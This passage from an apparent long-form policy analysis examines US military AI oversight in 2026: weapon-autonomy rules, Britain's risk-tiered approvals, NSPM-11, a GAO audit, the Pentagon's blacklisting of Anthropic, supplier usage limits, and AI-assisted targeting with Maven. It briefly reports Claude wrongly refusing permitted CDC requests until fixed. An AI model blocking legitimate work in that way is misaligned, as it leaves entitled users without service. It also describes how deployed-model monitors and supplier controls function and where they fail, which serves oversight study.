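It is unclear how far the proposal would reach. Its definition, read literally, leaves out a program that waits for a commander's approval, but the paper also says the directive would cover any agent inside the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which plainly would include the ranking program. Even if the Pentagon accepted the wider version, software that proposes targets for a person to select looks a lot like a semi-autonomous weapon, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review by the three officials. The ranking program would still become subject to the directive's requirements on testing, training and readable controls, which is worth having.

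Frequent updates would also make review difficult. If the leading model supplier changes every month, as the Pentagon's chief technology officer says, senior officials could not review every substantial change twice without stopping the work. Under a workable rule, they would probably have to approve a range of versions and uses together and set tests that every new version must pass.

Just Security's article argues for clarifying the Pentagon's categories rather than overhauling them. It would start with the limits of a "specific target group", which the case of the scattered tank formation left open. It also proposes that the Pentagon explain where AI agents fit in these categories when they plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The article's reasons for keeping the categories are that commanders, contractors, legislators and foreign governments need a shared vocabulary, and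 that contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms help them win contracts.

That is a good argument for clearer terms, which would settle many disputes about munitions. But the article also concedes that autonomy may no longer lie mainly in the weapon once weapons become parts of a larger network. Better definitions of weapons will do little to settle the truck's place on the list.

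### Britain's approvals by level of risk

The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Its rules cover AI throughout the ministry, including decision support as well as weapons, and require teams to assess ethical and safety risks over the life of a system. Each main part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who is responsible for how it applies the rules. Uses with higher assessed risk need more senior approval. The organisation that runs a project can approve lower-risk uses itself, while the most serious cases go to the top of the ministry and can reach ministers.

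The American directive does not require senior review of the ranking program because the program is not a weapon. Under the British approach, an official would have to ask how much harm a bad ranking could do, and the answer would determine who signs off. That seems the better question, but the team that wants the software has a reason to rate its risk low, and a low rating keeps the decision away from the people most likely to object. The American system has a similar weakness when a programme office decides that its own weapon is exempt, but an outsider can check whether a weapon has an autonomous mode much more easily than whether a "medium risk" rating is right.

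### NSPM-11 and the end of the 2024 rules

For less than two years, the United States also had a rule that applied to the ranking program. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), of October 2024, came with an AI governance framework that listed forbidden uses. One prohibition relevant to the truck barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained people oversaw the estimates and remained responsible for them. The framework also barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or remove humans from decisions on using nuclear weapons.

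Other uses, such as tracking individuals for military action based on biometrics alone or labelling someone a suspected terrorist, counted as "high-impact" and were lawful under conditions. Agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, have people outside the development team evaluate it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. They also had to train operators to watch for automation bias and keep a yearly inventory of such uses. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements in writing. There is little public evidence of how well agencies followed the rules, so the effect of losing them is hard to measure.

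NSPM-11 ended these rules on 5 June 2026. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) reports that the White House said the old memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

The new memorandum has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
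- Adaptation: they should draw on commercial and open-source technology from many suppliers.
- Assurance: AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test them.
- Accountability: commanders and agency heads remain responsible, and agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

Assurance is the pillar that matters most for review. The White House defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when needed. That definition isn't limited to weapons, so in principle the program that ranked the truck has to meet it. But the memorandum has no counterpart to the ban on untested casualty estimates, and no public list of uses that trigger an independent evaluation. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from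 the privacy campaign group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service".

Some of the old requirements could return. The governance policy that the memorandum ordered is supposed to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which require testing, impact assessments and monitoring for high-impact AI. The White House also ordered a classified annex, a training curriculum, a joint strategy for managing AI risk, a reserve of outside experts and faster purchasing, along with several clauses on suppliers.

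The update to Directive 3000.09 was due by about 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon must review the directive every year from then on. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The memorandum says the update should take account of fast-changing AI, respect the chain of command and fit the four pillars. These aims are broad enough that they could justify either a wider scope or fewer reviews. No news report had described a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. The department may have finished a draft and kept it internal, but programme managers who have not seen it still have to use the old flowchart. Senators have proposed putting the review into law.

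### What the auditors found

Written procedures depend on the people who carry them out, and the best recent evidence about those people comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The report examined how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", its programme for making AI lawful, safe and trustworthy. Six tenets from a 2021 memo guide the programme, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 pieces of work.

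The auditors surveyed officials in ten parts of the department about ten selected AI projects, including tools for recognising targets and processing surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, according to an NPR story carried by KJZZ. Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

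These results are weak evidence about the Pentagon's use of AI as a whole. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3 per cent of them, and GAO selected the ten. Even if the ten had been drawn at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Some projects were at an early stage, when a manager might reasonably not know who will monitor the finished system. The survey recorded what officials said and did not measure whether the target recogniser works.

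The six who identified risks may be a good sign, because the tenets encourage teams to look for ways their systems could fail in battle. The four whose requirements did not match the tenets are more troubling, because testers check a system against its requirements. If the requirements for a target recogniser don't include warning the operator when an identification is uncertain, it can pass every test and still give no warning. None of this was strictly a breach, though. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and lack the force of a department instruction.

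The findings about the oversight office don't depend on the small survey. The office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 pieces of work were still incomplete in April. The council where different parts of the department discuss such problems stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed only in August 2025. Officials from four of those parts said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had in the meantime.

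Before an autonomous weapon that uses AI is fielded, the three senior officials must verify that it is consistent with the 2022 plan, but almost half of that plan remained unfinished. In August 2025, the Pentagon's chief AI office also stopped reporting to the deputy secretary and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, who leads the push to adopt AI and also signs the development review. One person can carry out both duties honestly, but the change leaves one fewer independent official in the process.

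The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also changed. In 2021 the phrase referred mainly to requirements the department would set for itself. GAO reports that under the department's January 2026 strategy it includes using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which rules out certain restrictions by suppliers on how the department uses their models.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give its Responsible AI Council a charter and act on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

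### When delay is the danger

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth raises the serious objection that waiting also gets people killed. In a January speech he complained that staffing and committee cycles took months and years, and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". For example, if a base has no working jammer because the paperwork is in its fifth month, an attack drone will get through and endanger the people there, not the reviewer.

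On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum that applies this reasoning to weapons against drones. A spokesperson for the task force in charge said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memorandum requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. It also gives every approval step an owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an approving office hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office.

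Other parts of the memorandum shorten the checks. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Approving officials must use test results and clearances that another part of the government already has. Where tests show low or manageable risk, these officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals while the longer documents are being completed. The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use.

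Many of these weapons were already exempt from the senior review, including jammers and supervised guns that defend manned bases against drone attacks. The memorandum therefore puts pressure on the safety, legal and technical reviews, which exempt weapons must still pass.

A rough calculation helps to show when a review is worth its delay. Let *q* be the chance that a system has a dangerous fault, *c* the chance that the review finds it, and *H* the harm if the force fields it with the fault. Let *h* be the harm expected in each week without the system, and *w* the number of weeks the review takes. The review saves more than it costs when *q* × *c* × *H* is greater than *h* × *w*. Suppose 5 per cent of systems have a fault that would kill 20 people, and a review finds 60 per cent of such faults. It then saves 0.6 lives on average. If the base expects to lose 0.1 lives a week without protection,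 the review is worth doing for up to six weeks. (The figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate.)

Reusing another service's test results reduces *w* with little effect on *c*, provided the conditions match. A jammer that caused no trouble at a desert base may interfere with aircraft near a city. A deadline is different because a lawyer who has ten days may look less closely. Hegseth's argument is strongest where requests sit unread in a queue, because nobody is finding faults during that time, and weaker where the time saved comes out of testing.

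The memorandum's incentives also mostly favor fielding systems quickly. Under a corrected copy dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. A tester who wants two more weeks because a jammer behaved strangely near a runway now has to record that delay as a risk, and her superiors will see it. The corrected copy also dropped a line under which a deputy general counsel would have helped coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now reach the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force, which is responsible for getting counter-drone systems to the people who need them.

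## Limits set by the companies that supply the models

Government officials carry out all the reviews described so far. The company that built a model may also want a say, because it knows how the model tends to fail or objects to some uses. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, fought in public and in court over how much say a supplier should have.

### What a supplier can still control

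A company that sells a model as an online service can limit how customers use it. Customers agree to a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. The company trains the model to refuse some requests, and separate software filters the model's inputs and outputs. Staff can investigate a suspicious account, and the company can change the model or cut the customer off the same day.

Most of a supplier's controls stop working on a closed government network. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the arrangement for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that national-security agencies have used since March 2025. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score,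 but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The usage policy is "a purely contractual limit", so Anthropic would have to learn from someone else that an officer had broken it before it could complain or end the contract.

Trained refusals remain after the move because they are in the weights, but they are a crude tool. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal also depends on the information in the request. A program's request for every vehicle in a valley with a long tube on its back may come from an analyst who will check each one, or from a weapon that will attack them all. The model cannot distinguish between the two unless the prompt includes that information.

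Updates give the supplier some leverage. Anthropic can't patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider test before letting it replace the old one. Anthropic could train the new model differently or decline to offer it. That would soon affect a department that wants the newest model every few months, but not an operation already under way.

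A supplier can also place its own security-cleared staff inside the deployment. They could catch misuse that the company would otherwise miss, if the contract lets them inspect the work and act on what they find.

### How the Pentagon came to ban Claude

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract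 for AI services.

Two incidents made the talks worse. According to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

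On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it still refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

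More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then ordered that the company be designated and barred firms that work with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated business. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported that ban. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

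The procedure was also flawed. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. Instead, Michael wrote the four-page assessment while he was still negotiating with the company he was assessing.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. One, Section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers manipulation by "any person".

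| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Judgment | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against it | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

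Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had not let the company respond beforehand. She saw no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was arguing mainly that it could not trust Anthropic. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to buy from another supplier.

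The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, and in September the majority relied instead on Claude's training and on possible updates.

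Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company that deliberately trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating how the model works. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press story *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, carried by myMotherLode. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as section 3252, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

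The courts also drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Steptoe reports that the appeals court counted Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency as a sign that it might fail in an operation. That was presumably the CDC episode, in which Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the fix. The refusal came from a model that had not gone through military testing. It is fair evidence that trained refusals can surprise a customer, but much weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which is a different model.

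Katsas's reasoning could apply to every large AI company, not just Anthropic, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, at a minimum those for help with a nerve agent. Read literally, the ruling would let the Pentagon treat any of these refusals as manipulation whenever it reasonably feared that they might interfere with its work.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers, and the designation does not cover civilian agencies. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C.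 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and a rehearing would not by itself lift the designation.

Neither side has softened its position in public. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description of the terms is hard to reconcile with the court record. According to RedState's account of the appeal, Anthropic had allowed weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Michael may have meant the older restrictions that Anthropic gave up during the talks.

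### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the ban and published parts of it. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also listed safeguards: the models run only in the cloud and not on drones, the company keeps control of its safety software, and employees with security clearances stay involved. A few days later, it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

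Google has said less about its terms. In February 2025 it removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance from its published principles. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's classified contract allows any lawful government purpose. According to the report, the contract also states that the model should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems, and did not mention any exceptions like Anthropic's.

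OpenAI's weapons clause sounds like a ban, but it forbids using a model to choose targets only if some law or policy requires human control. Suppose the munition circling over the valley used an OpenAI model, through a data link, to choose which launcher to attack. Directive 3000.09 does not require human control, so if the munition has passed its senior review, the clause probably permits the attack.

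The clause would also weaken if the Pentagon relaxed its policy, and the White House ordered a new version of the directive about three months after OpenAI signed. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes can't loosen it. That may be right, depending on wording that is not all public. Even then, the contract would preserve only what the 2023 directive already required.

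The term "intentional" surveillance has a similar weakness. An agency could search a bulk data set for foreigners, collect data on thousands of Americans along the way, and say it had not intended to.

OpenAI's practical safeguards may therefore matter more than the wording of its contract. A model that runs only in the cloud can't steer a drone that has lost its data link, and an engineer with a security clearance may notice a use that nobody mentioned in the contract talks. Judge Lin recounts that Amodei, however, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. His assessment was not neutral, since he was writing about a rival on the day he lost the customer.

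Anthropic's limits are stronger because they don't depend on Pentagon policy, but they are also imprecise. A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" would still leave people arguing about whether it covers the swarm whose target, a tank formation, scatters. Neither company's limits would have changed the strike on the truck, because the software ranked the target and a commander gave the order, which both sets of terms allow.

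### NSPM-11's clauses on suppliers

In June, while both lawsuits were under way, the White House set its own policy in NSPM-11. Suppliers must not be able to disable, degrade or alter a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with firms that show a pattern of violating this requirement.

The first clause adds little for Claude Gov, since Anthropic already could not change the model after delivery. It matters more for models that a supplier continues to run or maintain. If OpenAI tightened a filter on a model in classified use, it would arguably be altering a fielded system and would need permission first. OpenAI's control over its safety software may therefore be more limited than it appears.

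There is a good reason for the rule, since a commander who tested a targeting tool on Monday needs it to behave the same way on Thursday. But if a company discovers that its model labels timber lorries as launchers, it has to ask the Pentagon before fixing the model or switching it off. Unless the Pentagon can answer such requests quickly, the rule could keep a model with a known fault in use.

The first clause does not seem to cover refusals trained into a system before delivery, because nobody alters the system after fielding it. The Pentagon can find such refusals in testing, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling it can also treat them as a supply chain risk.

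It is less clear what counts as a contrary pattern of conduct. Switching off a model twice in wartime surely would, and insisting on a contract term might, so a company that depends on federal work has good reason not to insist.

### Who should set the limits

The government's case starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off funding and courts can stop unlawful orders, but nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made this argument to the D.C. Circuit. According to the institute's summary in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds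 Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

There are also practical reasons not to let suppliers set the limits. A supplier doesn't see the intelligence behind an operation, so it is badly placed to judge one. A force that buys from seven companies could end up with seven lists of forbidden uses, and a new board could revise any of them. Even people who like Anthropic's limits have reason to worry that a company with other politics might refuse to let its model help defend an ally. Michael's account of the phone call best illustrates the practical problem, since a commander with ninety seconds to decide cannot call a supplier in San Francisco.

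Anthropic replies that it never asked to approve operations. In his email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowledge of how the company's models behave, including their "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A crane manufacturer may similarly state the heaviest load a crane can lift and refuse to supply it for heavier loads. The builder can still buy a different crane, so the manufacturer does not control the building site. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one.

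Punishing a supplier for a refusal is different from deciding to buy elsewhere. In its request for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Safety also suffers if companies learn to keep quiet, because the maker of a model often knows about a weakness first. It will be slower to put a warning in writing if doing so could lose it the contract and the goodwill of every other defence contractor.

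A supplier's power to limit military use depends largely on how easily the military can replace it. If only one company's model can do a job, that company's refusal works as a veto, even if the company doesn't call it one. By Michael's account, the Pentagon had moved most of Claude's classified work to other suppliers by September, which suggests that Anthropic never had a lasting veto. Its leverage was still uncomfortable for the Pentagon, because the move took about half a year and the United States was at war with Iran for part of that time. Even Lawfare, a legal site critical of the designation, granted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

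On this evidence, the Pentagon had good reason to look for another supplier but much less reason to treat Anthropic as a threat. Simply not renewing the contract would have protected commanders from an unwilling supplier. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's claim that no milder measure was available, but Judge Lin found no sign in the record that officials had considered one.

### Tests and statutes as a middle way

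Anthropic's two limits raise different problems, and a compromise would probably have to treat them separately.

The limit on autonomous weapons is based mostly on their reliability, which can be measured. Amodei said in February that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. The two sides could agree in advance on realistic trials and an acceptable rate of wrong attacks, and lift the limit for any model that passed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision, so a joint test would mainly add Anthropic's knowledge of where the model is likely to fail.

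The Pentagon and the supplier would find it hard to agree on the rate, and proving a very low one would take thousands of trials for each new model. Someone would also have to settle disagreements about the results. If the Pentagon did, the supplier's role would be only advisory, and if the supplier did, the two would be back to arguing about vetoes. An outside laboratory whose staff have security clearances could decide instead, but both sides would have to trust it.

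Testing would not settle the limit on surveillance, because a model that tracks Americans flawlessly is more worrying than one that makes mistakes. The government's argument about elected officials supports having Congress set this limit. A statute could forbid particular uses whichever company supplied the model, and neither a new defence secretary nor a new board could change it alone. Members of Congress have proposed several such limits. Until one passes, "any lawful use" includes uses that are legal only because lawmakers did not foresee them.

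In the meantime, a supplier could agree by contract to list every trained refusal and known weakness before delivery, and not to change the model afterwards without the Pentagon's consent. In return, the Pentagon could have a named official sign for each weakness it chose to accept, which would record who approved using a model against its maker's advice.

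## Approving a strike that AI has helped to plan

Once the Pentagon has a model on terms it accepts, officers can use it to plan attacks. Armed forces call the process from finding a target to assessing the damage the targeting cycle or the kill chain. The Cove lists six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Dividing the process into nine steps shows more clearly what each person has to approve, and on what information.

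### Nine steps from detection to assessment

For the truck in the clearing, the steps look roughly like this:

| Step | What AI can do | What the person sees | What the person can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Search video, satellite images and radar | A box around an object | Everything the software missed |
| Identification | Label the object and score its confidence | "Missile launcher, 0.91" | How often that score is right in this valley |
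| Nomination | Rank targets and attach sources | A list with the truck in second place | Whether the sources share one origin |
| Legal review | Summarise the file | The summary, and the file if there is time | Facts that nobody put in the file |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Combine blast size with nearby buildings | A number of likely casualties | Who is actually indoors |
| Choice of weapon | Match aircraft and munitions to the target | Two or three options | Options the software dropped |
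| Commander's approval | Assemble everything on one screen | A finished package | Doubts that analysts recorded elsewhere |
| Strike | Steer the munition | Live video, or only a launch report | Changes since the last picture |
| Assessment | Compare images from before and after | Damage to the target | In many cases, who died |

These are the most capable versions of the tools. The hypothetical system that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe does much of this work, but public records don't show how many real strikes involve AI at every step.

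Detection has the longest record. *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the country's Avengers software identifies 70 per cent of enemy equipment in real time, from more than 100,000 video streams a month. In early tests, Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Current versions are presumably better, though no public test shows by how much.

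A system with a good detection rate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a region contains 10 launchers and 1,000 timber lorries, and the software finds 9 of the launchers but also mislabels 2 per cent of the lorries as launchers. The analyst gets 29 alerts, 20 of them for lorries. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the system finds 90 per cent of launchers, even though more than two thirds of its alerts are wrong.

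The software can also detect a vehicle correctly without establishing who is in it. This happened during the 2019 American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, when Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports the account of a survivor named Barakat, who says he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

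Later steps often fail to catch a wrong identification because they start from it. If the file lists a building as a barracks, the lawyer will probably find it a lawful target, the estimate of civilian harm will be low, and a weapon suited to a barracks will seem appropriate. This can happen even when everyone does their job properly. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that software has a similar problem, because militaries chain several algorithms together and each one passes its flaws to the next.

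### The Maven Smart System

Maven began as a set of image-recognition algorithms. Shabibi, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, says they reached American forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google worked on the project until its staff protested in 2018. Palantir then took over and supplied the Maven Smart System, which shows the algorithms' results and much other information on a single display.

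Maven now combines more than 150 data inputs, including drone video, radar, satellite images and text, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. It uses them to produce a common picture of the battlefield and lists of proposed targets. An officer reviews its recommendations and either authorises a strike or forwards the target for further approval, as Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* explains.

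The language models' role is much less clear. Vision of Humanity says Claude turns intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The distinction between targets and points of interest may matter little in practice, because officers will look for targets mostly among the points they receive.

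Just Security reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer also credited Grok in a sworn declaration, filed in June 2026 in a lawsuit against xAI. He stated that Grok's government version had contributed to Maven workflows that helped deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Contributing to a workflow could mean anything from editing a summary to proposing targets. A sworn declaration is better evidence than a press briefing, but this one gives little basis for judging how much Grok influenced any one strike.

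Retired General Joseph Votel, a former head of US Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. That speed is useful, because an analyst who doesn't have to watch ten hours of empty road could spend them checking who lives beside the target. But a force can also use the saved time for more targets, and commanders at war will be strongly tempted to do that.

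There is little evidence on whether Maven has made strikes safer for civilians. Shabibi's analysis for the monitoring group Airwars found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the military has kept secret which strikes used the algorithms, and the Trump administration had already loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

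Poor records may prevent even the military from finding out whether targeting software makes more mistakes than people do. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identifies Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in Iraq in February 2024, as the first known civilian death in a series of strikes that the United States acknowledged planning with AI. A senior official had boasted about AI's part in finding the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know". If that means nobody recorded which targets came from the software, no investigator can compare its mistakes with those people make.

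### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

The declaration's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours averages one every 2.9 minutes. The first day was faster, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds. Just Security calls that a tenfold increase on what the military could process before Maven. A Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American forces had struck 5,500 targets by 11 March, and cites an Israeli official's figure of 3,400 struck by Israel. The American average over those twelve days was still about one target every three minutes.

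None of this means that somebody approved each strike in three minutes. If *k* teams work in parallel around the clock, and a share *f* of the 2,000 targets needs fresh work, then each of those targets can get 5,760 × *k* / (2,000 × *f*) minutes of a team's time. Neither *k* nor *f* is public, and they change the answer enormously:

| Teams | All targets need fresh work | 80 per cent prepared before the war |
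|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 20 | 58 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 50 | 2.4 hours | 12 hours |

Fifty-eight minutes may be plenty for a radar station in the desert but far too little for a house in a city. The analyst, the lawyer and whoever estimates civilian harm also have to share that time.

Extra teams don't help if one commander must give final approval for every target. A general who worked sixteen hours a day and personally approved all 2,000 would have less than two minutes for each. Armed forces avoid this by delegating approval to lower ranks or approving targets in batches. One approval may also cover a base with seven buildings, which the declaration might count as seven targets.

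The right-hand column rests on the generous assumption that a target prepared before the war needs no more attention during it. Planners build target files over years in peacetime, with more care than anyone can manage in the first days of a war. But files can go out of date as buildings change, and the deadliest known mistake of the campaign came from an old file.

### The strike on the school in Minab

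On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

Public evidence of American responsibility is strong. Of the countries in the war, only the United States uses Tomahawk missiles. The New York Times verified a video of one hitting the naval base next to the school, and analysts identified fragments found at the school as Tomahawk parts. Officials told reporters in March that a preliminary military inquiry had also found the United States responsible. The government has still not publicly accepted this. President Trump at first blamed Iran and said in July that he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

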